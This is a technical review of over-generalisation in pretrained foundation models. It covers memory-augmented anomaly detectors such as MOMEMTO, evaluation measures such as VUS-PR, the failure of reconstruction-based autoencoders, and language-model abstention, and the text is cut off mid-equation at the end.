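# Over-generalisation in pretrained foundation models and retrieval-based memory as a remedy

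## Pretrained models, unfamiliar inputs and external memory

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that its developers train once on broad data and others then apply to many tasks and domains. Such models write text, classify images, forecast demand and monitor machinery. Their breadth carries the risk that they will treat an input unlike their training data as familiar and give a wrong response with no sign of trouble. Researchers call this over-generalisation. One proposed remedy is an external memory, a collection of stored items separate from the model that the model consults each time it runs.

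Anomaly detection, the task of spotting faults in a stream of measurements, illustrates the problem. Suppose a monitoring system has a pretrained model reproduce each stretch of readings and raises an alarm when the copy differs too much from the original. A temperature sensor on a pump has hovered around 20 degrees for weeks, rising and falling slightly with each cycle. A fault then lifts the readings to around 35 degrees, but they keep the same rhythm. The model accurately reproduces both the rhythm and the new level, so the difference stays small and the system raises no alarm.

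The pump example is invented, but Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the same behaviour in MOMENT, a time-series foundation model, in *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model*. They shifted test sequences to levels outside the training range while keeping the shape similar, and set the alarm threshold at the largest error on the training samples. Several of the shifted sequences had errors below the threshold, so they raised no alarm. MOMENT also closely reproduced a labelled anomaly in a benchmark series, including its shifted level. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) shows a similar miss on a smooth anomaly.

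Over-generalisation does not cause these models to miss every anomaly. MOMENT could not reproduce a sharp one-point spike, so it detected that anomaly. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that a pretrained forecasting model's errors peak at the boundaries of anomalies, so a system of that kind may flag the initial jump but not the rest of the anomaly.

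### From readings to an alarm

Pretraining is a model's first, long round of training, on broad data and for no single application. Goswami, Szafer and colleagues (2024) assembled the pretraining data for *MOMENT* from four public repositories, with time series from electricity grids, weather stations, human bodies, spacecraft and web servers. The model takes 512 consecutive readings and cuts them into 64 patches of eight. During pretraining, they hid 30% of the patches at random and adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, to minimise its error in filling the gaps. The largest version has about 385 million weights.

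The model has two parts. An encoder turns each patch into an encoding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model (1,024 numbers per patch in the largest MOMENT). A decoder turns encodings back into readings. Users can then fine-tune the model by training it a second time, more briefly, on data from their own task. For anomaly detection, they use normal data, which are examples that define how the monitored system behaves when nothing is wrong.

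Detection rests on the reconstruction error, the difference between an input and the model's attempt to reproduce it. Yoon and colleagues square it at each time point:

$$s_t = (x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual reading and $\hat{x}_t$ is the copy. The hope is that a model trained only to rebuild normal data will rebuild faults badly. Reconstruction error is one warning signal, meaning anything a system uses to flag trouble. Others include distance from known examples, low confidence, and abstention, where a model declines to answer.

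MOMENT re-centres and re-scales each window before cutting it into patches, and reverses this step at the end. Goswami and colleagues normalise like this so that one model can handle series on very different scales. However, when a window of pump data lies entirely at the new level, normalisation removes the only feature that marks the fault. Subtracting the mean turns readings of 34, 35 and 36 into −1, 0 and 1, and does the same to 19, 20 and 21, so the encoder receives the same numbers either way. This is consistent with how Yoon and colleagues interpret their own result, which is that MOMENT follows the shape of a sequence more than its level.

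### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is unfamiliar to a model, or out-of-distribution, when it does not resemble the model's training data.

An unfamiliar reading may still be normal. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that the same event can be an anomaly in one application and normal in another. The pump at 35 degrees may have a failing bearing, or it may be warmer because of summer weather. Yoon and colleagues show a benchmark series whose level moves well away from the training data, although most of the new stretch is labelled normal. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar reading would raise many false alarms on that series.

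The same terms apply to language models, which are pretrained to predict text. A question about an obscure person or a recent event can be unfamiliar in this sense, and the model may give a fluent but wrong answer when it should have abstained.

### How a memory lookup works

Engineers add a memory to an existing pretrained model, which they call the backbone. A lookup begins with a query, usually the encoding of the current input. The system computes a similarity score between the query and every stored item, keeps the few best matches, and converts their scores into weights that sum to one. (These weights are shares in a mixture and have nothing to do with the weights inside the model.) In the version that Yoon and colleagues use, the score of item $m_i$ for query $q$, and the share $w_k$ of each of the top $K$ items, are

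$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot m_i}{\tau}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

The dot product $q \cdot m_i$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the best match outweighs the others.

Suppose a store holds five items whose dot products with the query are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. With $K = 3$ and $\tau = 0.3$, the settings in their experiments, the top three scores are 3.0, 2.67 and 2.0, and the shares are 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. In the simplest design, the system then passes on a blend of the three items in those proportions.

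If all five dot products were 0.5 lower, as might happen with an input that resembles nothing in the store, the shares would still be 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, because the formula depends only on differences between scores. The lookup therefore returns a full-strength blend however poor the best match is. A poor match shows up in the raw similarities but not in the shares, so a system can detect it only if it was designed to keep and use those similarities.

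Some systems skip the blending, either because they need only the distance to the nearest items or because they insert the retrieved text into a language model's input, and the model determines which parts are relevant.

### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in a store

*Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with and without an external store of text. An ordinary language model computes $y = f_\theta(x)$, where the output $y$ depends on the input $x$ and the weights $\theta$, so all its knowledge about the world must be stored in $\theta$. With an external store, a search component first finds relevant text $z$, and the model computes $y = f_\theta(x, z)$.

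To correct knowledge in the weights, developers must train further or try to edit the weights, which takes compute and may damage other knowledge. To correct a store, they add or delete a document. They can also check an answer by reading what the search returned, whereas it is much harder to find where $\theta$ holds a given fact. Asai and colleagues argue for retrieval, but they also note that the store may lack helpful text and that irrelevant text can mislead the model. Another limit is that the formula still includes the weights $\theta$, so a model with a store keeps whatever habits pretraining gave it, including any habit of answering when it should abstain.

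Anomaly detectors use two kinds of external memory. A prototype memory is a small set of learned items that summarise normal data. Training produces these items, as it does the model's weights, but they are stored separately, so the distinction between weights and external memory is slightly blurred. A memory bank holds encodings of actual examples, which the system searches for the nearest matches to an input.

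A memory can do three different jobs:

- **Limit.** Yoon and colleagues rebuild each input partly from prototypes of normal data, so that a fault should come out looking normal and leave a large reconstruction error.
- **Distance.** Park and Kang (2026), in *PaAno*, keep a memory bank of normal patches and score new readings by how far their encodings lie from the nearest stored ones.
- **Information.** In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents and places them in a language model's input before it answers.

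Restricting a model's options is a different task from giving it more information, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives every time point an anomaly score, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alarm. Results depend heavily on the threshold, so researchers prefer measures that cover all thresholds at once. *VUS* (Boniol, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) defines the main ones, and an example with ten points is enough to show how they work.

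Suppose the fault covers time points 6 and 7, and the other eight points are normal. The table ranks the points from highest to lowest anomaly score, and each row shows the result of setting the threshold just below that point's score. Recall is the share of anomalous points that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalous. The false positive rate is the share of normal points that the detector flags.

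| Rank | Time point | Label | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | normal | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 6 | anomaly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 2 | normal | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/8 |
| 4 | 7 | anomaly | 1 | 1/2 | 2/8 |
| 5–10 | the rest | normal | 1 | falls to 1/5 | rises to 1 |

AUC-ROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous point outranks a randomly chosen normal one. The detector ranks 13 of the 16 possible pairs correctly, for a score of 0.81. A random ranking averages 0.5.

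AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each time recall rises, the precision at that point is multiplied by the size of the rise, and the products are added. If recall rises twice by ½ and precision is ½ both times, the AUC-PR is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.5. A random ranking scores roughly the share of anomalous points in the data, so this baseline is low when anomalies are rare.

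The gap between AUC-ROC and AUC-PR widens as anomalies become rarer. Adding 90 easy normal points at the bottom of the ten-point ranking raises AUC-ROC to 0.98 but leaves AUC-PR at 0.5. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) shows a detector that misses two anomalies despite an AUC-ROC of 0.97. In the original ten-point example, a detector that over-generalised completely would copy points 6 and 7 better than any others, rank them last, and score 0 on AUC-ROC and 0.16 on AUC-PR.

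Both measures count the alarm at point 5 as a false alarm, although it came one step before the fault and would probably be useful to an operator. VUS-PR puts a buffer around each anomaly and gives partial credit for alarms inside the buffer. With a buffer of one point on each side, the alarm at point 5 counts as √½, or about 0.71, of a hit, and the precision of the top two points rises from 0.5 to 0.85. VUS-PR also multiplies recall by the share of separate anomalies that the detector flagged at least once. It repeats the calculation for every buffer length from zero to a chosen maximum and averages the results.

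The tolerance raises the VUS-PR of even random scores. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that purely random scores average a VUS-PR of 0.03 with no buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 points. A VUS-PR of 0.3 is therefore more impressive under a short buffer than under a long one.

### The TSB-AD-U benchmark

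Much of the evidence on memory in anomaly detection comes from TSB-AD-U, the single-sensor half of a benchmark by Liu and Paparrizos. They built it because they considered earlier test sets unreliable. Some had inconsistent labels, and others had nearly all their anomalies near the end. Four annotators, with help from detection algorithms, removed faulty series and kept 870 from 23 datasets. The sources include heart recordings, spacecraft telemetry, server metrics, stock trades and a water treatment plant under simulated attack.

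Liu and Paparrizos evaluate detectors on 350 of these series and use a separate 48 to choose settings. They sampled the largest datasets down so that none would dominate. The evaluation series average about 52,000 points, of which 4.5% are anomalous. Each begins with a training segment that a detector may learn from, and the detector is then scored on the full series, including that segment.

Scores are low by the standards of other fields. In the original comparison of 32 detectors, the best average VUS-PR was 0.42, for Sub-PCA, a decades-old statistical technique applied to short windows. Fine-tuned MOMENT averaged 0.39. Scores also vary widely between datasets. The same MOMENT model scored 0.94 on a set of ocean measurements and 0.00 on a synthetic set of chaotic curves.

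Results are much safer to compare within one paper's tables than across papers, because window lengths and normalisation differ between studies. Yoon and colleagues report a VUS-PR of 0.31 for fine-tuned MOMENT on the same 350 series, but they used windows of 512 points, while Liu and Paparrizos tried 64 to 256. Yoon and colleagues also computed each series' mean and spread from the training segment alone, whereas *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) used the whole series, including anomalies.

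MOMENT may have been pretrained on parts of the benchmark, because its pretraining data include the training portions of an earlier anomaly-detection collection. Liu and Paparrizos tested this by scoring MOMENT, without fine-tuning, on series that its developers had held back from pretraining. Its VUS-PR fell from 0.38 on the benchmark to 0.12. KShapeAD, a clustering method with no pretraining, fell only from 0.40 to 0.32 on the same series. The held-back series are evidently somewhat harder, but that explains only a small part of MOMENT's drop. Prior exposure is the most likely explanation for the rest.

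## What counts as over-generalisation

Two papers can both report less over-generalisation and have measured different things, so the term needs an exact definition. Let $s(x)$ be the warning signal for an input $x$, arranged so that higher values mean more trouble, and let $t$ be the threshold at which the system warns. Over-generalisation is the share of inputs deserving a warning for which the signal falls below the threshold:

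$$O(t) = P\big(s(x) < t \mid x \text{ deserves a warning}\big)$$

An input should trigger a warning if it is unfamiliar and the response that suits familiar inputs would be wrong for it. In anomaly detection, that response is to treat the readings as normal, which is wrong if the monitored machine has a fault.

A system that warned about everything would score a perfect zero. The rate therefore needs a partner, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of inputs deserving no warning that trigger one anyway:

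$$F(t) = P\big(s(x) \ge t \mid x \text{ deserves no warning}\big)$$

### Trading one error for the other

Suppose a plant checks 1,000 windows of pump readings, of which 50 contain an unfamiliar fault and 950 are normal. Its engineers then add a memory to the detector, with these invented results:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed, out of 50 | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 19 | 95 |
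| Over-generalisation rate | 60% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 10% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 51% | 30% |

Over-generalisation falls by two thirds, while false alarms rise fivefold. The plant misses 20 fewer faults but has 76 more false alarms, so it gains only if a missed fault costs more than 3.8 times as much as a false alarm.

Even then, the memory may have added nothing, because lowering $t$ on the original detector would also catch more faults and raise more false alarms. The memory helped only if the original detector could not reach the same 20% and 10% this way. A fair comparison holds one rate fixed and compares the other, or covers all thresholds at once, as AUC-ROC and AUC-PR do.

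Yoon and colleagues quantify over-generalisation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of normal and anomalous scores. At threshold $t$, the gap is $1 - O(t) - F(t)$. Adding their memory to MOMENT raised the KS from 0.43 to 0.53. If anomalies mostly score above normal points, the lowest achievable sum of the two error rates fell from 0.57 to 0.47, but the KS does not show which rate improved. The standard statistic also ignores the sign of the gap, so a detector that reconstructed every anomaly better than any normal window, the worst possible over-generalisation, would get the maximum KS of 1.

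### Faults copied too well, questions answered too readily

In anomaly detection, a model over-generalises when it reproduces faults too well. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) described this in autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. Some rebuilt abnormal inputs well even though they had trained only on normal ones. *Normality Constraint Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in time-series foundation models, including forecasting models. For a forecasting model, $s(x)$ is the squared gap between the forecast and the readings that follow.

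Li, Chen and Xing (2023), in *Memory Mechanism for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, define the problem differently. In their version, a reconstruction model's performance $Q$ falls as the number of kinds of normal data, $\xi$, or the model's capacity, $C$, increases:

$$Q \propto \frac{1}{\xi \, C}$$

This definition includes a suspected cause but leaves out the anomaly, which can also greatly affect severity, as the paper's own results show. The paper trains an autoencoder on nine of the ten handwritten digits and treats the tenth as the anomaly, keeping the number of classes and the size of the network the same each time. The plain autoencoder's AUC-ROC was 0.86 when the missing digit was 2 but 0.12 when it was 1, so it usually reconstructed 1s better than the digits it had trained on. A quoted rate of over-generalisation therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to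 measure it.

The definition with $s(x)$ and $t$ also covers a language model that answers when it should abstain. The signal is then 1 when the model abstains and 0 when it answers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an abstention rate, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, which equals $1 - O$. It also reports an over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, which equals $F$.

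A model can fail to abstain without over-generalising. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. When a question of a familiar kind is missing a detail, a wrong guess at that detail is an ordinary error.

Current models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports how often eight models abstained on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised every model's abstention rate, but the increase was small compared with the differences between models, and it was statistically clear for only two models. A model that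 abstains often may therefore tend to abstain in general, with little ability to identify the questions on which it should. Some abstentions may still have been right even when the correct answer was available, because the model could have chosen a wrong option.

Whether a model counts as over-generalising also depends on which signal is used to judge it. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compares two signals in small language models: perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the use of phrases such as "I don't know". Perplexity rose on unfamiliar material, but no model hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. A model trained on Classical Chinese hedged in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions, compared with 8.3% for familiar ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models represent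 internally whether a problem is solvable, yet fail to abstain on unsolvable ones. Such a model over-generalises if the user sees only its answers, but might not if a monitor could read the internal signal.

### Neighbouring failures

Familiarity and correctness are separate properties, which gives four cases:

| Input | Response is right | Response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ordinary success | Ordinary error |
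| Unfamiliar | Successful generalisation | Over-generalisation, unless the system warns |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that a safety monitor should catch wrong responses, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. They brightened photographs of animals and vehicles step by step and gave them to an image classifier. Its accuracy was 94% on the originals, 80% at the second brightness level and 38% at the fourth. A monitor that rejected every image at the second level would discard four right answers for each wrong one it stopped. Developers want foundation models to generalise successfully in this way, and a remedy that suppresses such generalisation adds false alarms.

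Overfitting has almost the opposite symptom. An overfitted model has learned the quirks of its training data and does badly on new data from the same source. An overfitted pump model trained on last month's normal readings would copy those well but this month's badly, which would raise false alarms. An over-generalising model copies both this month's normal readings and the fault well.

Hallucination, the usual name for fluent false statements by a language model, is a broader category than over-generalisation. It also includes misquoting a document in the input or getting a well-known date wrong. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the rate at which a model answers when it should have abstained, which comes close to $O$. All 100 questions in one of its tests call for abstention, so a program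 that always declined would get a perfect score. On a separate 50-item test that also included answerable items, GPT-4o with an instruction to abstain had a hallucination rate of zero but declined 10% of the answerable items.

Shortcut learning is a possible cause of over-generalisation. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that happened to go with the right answer in training, such as grass in pictures of cows. It may then confidently call an empty meadow a cow. Over-generalisation can also occur without a shortcut. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that sees an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one or the other. That feature could be a good way to tell cats from dogs, but training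 gave the classifier no reason to learn what distinguishes either animal from an aeroplane.

### Rare events and lucky guesses

Once a year, technicians flush the pump with cold water. If the training data cover only the spring, the flush is unfamiliar to the model, but raising an alarm would still be an error.

Detectors that equate normal with frequent will get this wrong. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) sets out such a scheme, taken from an earlier method called NormA. It describes normal behaviour as a set of patterns $N_i$ with weights $w_i$ that reflect how often each occurs, and scores a new stretch $T$ by its weighted distance to all of them:

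$$\text{score}(T) = \sum_i w_i \, d(N_i, T)$$

Suppose the daily cycle has a weight of 0.99, the flush has a weight of 0.01, and the distance between them is 10. An ordinary day then scores 0.1 and a flush scores 9.9, even though the flush exactly matches a stored normal pattern.

Unusual combinations of ordinary features cause the same problem. In *Red PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) imagine a detector trained to spot traffic violations on footage where every taxi driver happens to be a woman and every bus driver a man. The detector would probably flag a woman driving a bus lawfully. They call such cases pseudo-anomalies and count the resulting alarms as errors.

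A lucky guess is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks a language model which country an obscure Icelandic poet was born in. The model has no record of the poet, answers "Iceland" by analogy with other Icelandic poets, and is right. By the definition above, no warning was needed, because the response that suits familiar cases was also right here.

If the same tendency gives the right answer for 90 such poets out of 100, the other ten answers count as over-generalisation, and the rate measures the harm in those cases. One could argue that the model should have sounded less sure, but warning on all 100 would catch the ten errors and raise 90 false alarms. That could be worthwhile where errors do serious harm, and a stated confidence of 90% would serve the user better than either no warning or a refusal. Whether an input deserves a warning can also depend on the model, since another model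 might have answered "Denmark".

### Two worlds with the same training data

The pump whose temperature shifts from 20 to 35 degrees is the hardest case. The shift could mean that a bearing is failing or that the operator has chosen a hotter setting. The training data and the new readings are identical either way, so no detector can use them to tell which has happened.

A detector that receives only these data must compute the same score in both worlds. If the score is below the threshold, the detector over-generalises in the world with the failing bearing, and if it is above, the detector raises a false alarm in the world with the new setting. Randomising does not help, because a detector that warns with probability $p$ misses the fault with probability $1-p$ and raises the false alarm with probability $p$. The two error probabilities always sum to one, as they would for a coin toss.

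Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, for any way of scoring single inputs, there are unfamiliar distributions that the score detects no better than chance, even if the detector has the exact training distribution. For example, a detector that scores each roll of a die by its probability under a fair die gives every face the same score, so it cannot detect a faulty die that always lands on four. Treating fours as suspicious would catch that fault but miss a die that always lands on five.

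Despite these results, detection is still possible under some conditions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) proves several impossibility theorems but notes that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), a detector can learn the task if a minimum distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. That separation is an assumption, and it is in doubt for the pump, because somebody has to decide whether 15 degrees is a large distance or ordinary variation.

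It is tempting to avoid the decision by building a detector that is sensitive to everything. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, show what this costs. They model normal data as $d$ independent attributes, each with a standard bell-curve distribution, and an anomaly as a shift of size $\Delta$ in just one of them. The detector flags inputs that are improbable overall. For large $d$, the share of anomalies it catches is approximately

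$$\text{true positive rate} \approx F + \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{4\pi d}}\, e^{-y^2/2}$$

where $y$ sets the threshold and hence the false-alarm rate $F$. The advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. With a shift of three standard deviations and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector in this model catches about 85% of anomalies when it watches only the relevant attribute, and about 16% when it watches 100. Reiss and colleagues saw a similar pattern in medical records, where a nearest-neighbour detector of diabetes improved as they went from one attribute to four and then got worse as they added four more.

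Every remedy for over-generalisation therefore depends on an assumption about what may vary. A memory of prototypes recorded at 20 degrees is based on the assumption that the level should stay constant, whereas MOMENT's normalisation allows the level to vary. Cohen and colleagues make the assumption explicit by having the user name the attributes that the detector should ignore.

The argument applies only to the information that the detector receives, so a feed from the pump's control panel would separate the two worlds. The worlds also don't have to be equally likely. If four out of five level shifts at a plant are faults, warning about them is the better bet, and operators can check that proportion against the plant's own records.

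### Where the memory model does worse

Both situations appear in the TSB-AD-U benchmark. Yoon and colleagues built MOMEMTO, a memory-equipped version of MOMENT that pulls shifted readings back towards the level seen in training. They compared the two models series by series and picked out typical examples.

In a series where MOMEMTO succeeds and MOMENT fails, the labelled anomaly is simply a change of level. MOMENT copies the new level, while MOMEMTO rebuilds it closer to the old one, which produces a large error. MOMEMTO does worse on the series mentioned earlier, where most of the shifted stretch is labelled "normal". It produces large errors there too, so normal points score higher than the real anomalies. If 400 shifted normal points outrank ten true anomalies, for instance, any threshold that catches one of the ten has a precision of at most 2.4%.

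Yoon and colleagues attribute most cases of this kind to a shift between training and test data, and a smaller number to ambiguous or wrong labels. Such shifts are a widespread problem. *When Normality Shifts* (2026), on tabular data, notes that detectors trained without labels generally assume that normal data stay the same, and can perform much worse when those data change. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) explains that this happens because the trained model assigns low probability to both new normal data and true anomalies.

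But the shift cannot be the whole explanation, because MOMENT did better on the same series. MOMEMTO did worse because the level shifted and the model relies on the assumption that it should not. That assumption also produced its success on the other series, so it would be inconsistent to credit the memory when a shifted stretch is labelled anomalous and blame the data when a similar stretch is labelled normal. Large errors on shifted normal data are false alarms.

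The argument that some labels may be wrong is weaker. Liu and Paparrizos had already removed series with labels they judged to be wrong, although some errors could have survived. Yoon and colleagues doubt the label in their example because the segment looks unlike the training data. This assumes that unfamiliar readings are anomalous, which is the point in dispute. A maintenance log or the judgement of someone who knows the machine would be better evidence. Wrong labels could also have inflated MOMEMTO's scores on some of the series where it won, but Yoon and colleagues do not question those labels.

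The word "most" is based on visual inspection, with no counts and no stated cut-off between success and failure. A stronger test would cover every benchmark series whose level shifts, and report how often each model misses shifted stretches labelled anomalous and how often it flags those labelled normal.

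## Why reconstruction models reproduce anomalies

Reconstruction-based detection depends on two expectations, which Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, set out for medical scans. A model that has trained only on healthy images should rebuild a healthy image $x$ accurately. If the input also contains a lesion $\delta$, the model should still return the healthy version:

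$$x \to x, \qquad x + \delta \to x$$

The squared error would then be zero for the healthy scan and $\delta^2$ for the diseased one. However, training only minimises the model's error on normal data and does not constrain its output on other inputs, so a model that copied every input would achieve a perfect training score and detect no anomalies. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) states that low error on normal examples is not generally enough to make a good detector.

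Designers usually rely on compression to make the model reconstruct anomalies poorly. The encoding holds fewer numbers than the input, so it should keep only the information needed to describe normal data.

### Perfect copies far from the data

Compression does not guarantee this, as Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove for the simplest models. They start with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the few directions along which data vary most. Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be the top $d$ directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, so that $V^\top V = I$. PCA encodes an input $x$, written as a row of numbers, as $xV$ and rebuilds it as

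$$\hat{x} = x V V^\top$$

Now pick any row of $d$ numbers, $c$, and construct the input $a = cV^\top$. Its reconstruction is

$$\hat{a} = c\,V^\top V\,V^\top = c\,V^\top = a$$

The reconstruction error is exactly zero. Because $a$ has the same length as $c$, and $c$ can be arbitrarily long, the model perfectly reconstructs some inputs that lie arbitrarily far from all the training data.

A linear autoencoder, a network that only multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results, has the same flaw. At the best possible solution, its encoder and decoder weights multiply to the same $VV^\top$. Extra layers change nothing, because a chain of linear layers is equivalent to one. Constant terms only shift the origin to the average of the data.

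Suppose two sensors on a machine always give the same reading, and the training points lie on the diagonal between (1,1) and (3,3). A model that encodes each input as a single number learns the direction of the diagonal and reconstructs every input as the nearest point on that line.

| Input | Reconstruction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2), a normal reading | (2,2) | 0 |
| (2,3), a slight disagreement | (2.5,2.5) | 0.25 |
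| (100,100), far outside the normal range | (100,100) | 0 |

The reconstruction of (2,3) is off by 0.5 in each coordinate, so its mean squared error is 0.25. The point (100,100) is about 137 units from the nearest training point, but the error measures only the distance to the line and ignores the position along it, so no threshold can flag this point without also flagging all the normal data.

The proof shows that such points exist, but not that real faults resemble them. An anomaly in a random direction would almost certainly leave the line and produce some error. Structured faults are more worrying because they can stay on the line. For example, a linear model that reproduces a normal cycle perfectly also reproduces the same cycle at ten times the amplitude.

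### Blind spots in non-linear networks

Most practical detectors are non-linear. Many use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Bouman and Heskes argue that these networks can still behave linearly outside the training data. Beyond the edge of the data, each unit stays either on or off, which makes the network a linear map.

They tested this on synthetic two-dimensional data, with 100 points per cluster and networks that compressed each point to a single number. With one cluster, a ReLU network reconstructed a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the area occupied by the normal points. With two clusters, it also reconstructed an area between them. Sigmoid units, which level off at high and low inputs, stopped the region of low error from extending outward beyond the data. They still left a band of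 low error between two clusters, although no point in the band had a lower error than every normal point. Sigmoids are also harder to train in deep networks.

Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. It encoded each image as only two numbers, which let them map the whole encoding space. They decoded each point into an image, passed that image back through the network and recorded the reconstruction error. One of the decoded images shared features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, whereas the lowest error for a training image was 8.47. In a second network, trained on 0s and 1s, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, whereas the lowest error for a training image was 1.61.

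These examples are weak evidence of how often natural anomalies escape detection, because they were found by a deliberate search and generated by the decoder itself, so the decoder can necessarily output them. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, rebuilt the 4-5-7 network and tested it on ordinary images of the other seven digits. It ranked most of these real anomalies correctly, with an AUC-ROC of 0.87, despite being able to reconstruct some anomalies well.

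Bouman and Heskes also found that the problem did not appear in every network. It depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and a region of low error could vanish after one pass through the training data and reappear after the next. Some low-error regions were desirable, such as one that contained slanted 1s, which are unusual but normal. An engineer with only normal data cannot tell from the training error whether a low-error region is desirable or harmful, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for regions where a detector would miss anomalies before relying on it.

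### Copying, shared parts and strong decoders

Researchers disagree about why larger networks reproduce anomalies. One explanation is that the network learns an identity mapping, which copies the input to the output. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "identical shortcut" and discusses it for networks that must handle many kinds of object at once. The paper's network includes parts designed to block copying. With a single model for 15 categories of objects, it scored 96.5% at detecting anomalies, compared with 88.1% for the next-best method. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of copying alone.

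Cai and colleagues reply that a small enough encoding makes the identity mapping impossible. In their network, one linear layer compresses $D$ numbers to $d$, and another expands them back. To copy every input, the two weight matrices must multiply to the identity matrix:

$$W_1 W_2 = I_{D \times D}$$

This gives $D^2$ equations with $2Dd$ adjustable weights. Cai and colleagues conclude that there is no solution when $d < D/2$. There is also none for any other $d < D$, because the product of these matrices can preserve at most $d$ independent directions and so cannot equal the identity.

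Even if a model cannot copy every input, it can fail as a detector by copying some anomalies. The two-sensor model turns (2,3) into (2.5,2.5), so it has not learned the identity mapping, yet it reproduces the anomaly (100,100) exactly. Bouman and Heskes gave their digit network a two-number encoding partly to rule out the identity mapping as the cause of reproduced anomalies. Cai and colleagues also accept that networks with small encodings still reconstruct some abnormal regions.

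Cai and colleagues' experiments show that the size of the encoding matters. On one set of chest X-rays, cutting it from 128 numbers to 4 raised AUC-ROC from 0.61 to 0.73. On brain scans with tumours, the same cut lowered AUC-ROC from 0.87 to 0.71, and the best size was 32. They attribute the difference to brain scans varying more from one healthy person to another. They also chose the best sizes using test results, which an engineer without labelled anomalies could not do. Yamaç and colleagues also found that a larger encoding helped in the digit network, where increasing it from two numbers to nine raised AUC-ROC from 0.87 to 0.89.

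Another explanation is that anomalies share local features with normal data. Bouman and Heskes trace this idea to work by Havtorn and colleagues on a related type of autoencoder. A network that can draw strokes can draw an unfamiliar digit made of those strokes. This fits the results for the digit 1, which plain autoencoders rebuilt well both in the nine-digit test described earlier and in the 4-5-7 network. If the explanation is right, anomalies simpler than normal data should be especially easy to reproduce. Yamaç and colleagues observed this in a variational autoencoder (one that adds randomness to the encoding) trained on sharp photographs. Its squared error on strongly blurred photographs was roughly a ninth of its squared error on sharp ones, so it scored the blurred photographs as less anomalous.

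Yoon and colleagues give a third explanation, that over-generalisation arises when the encoder captures the distinctive features of an anomaly or when the decoder has enough capacity to rebuild them. They therefore gave MOMEMTO a small, two-layer decoder.

Weakening the decoder has a price, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Task-Specific Training Necessary for Anomaly Detection?*. Normal inputs vary in harmless ways, and a tight bottleneck shrinks those variations. To restore them, the decoder must amplify:

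$$\text{decoder gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1-\eta}{\sigma}$$

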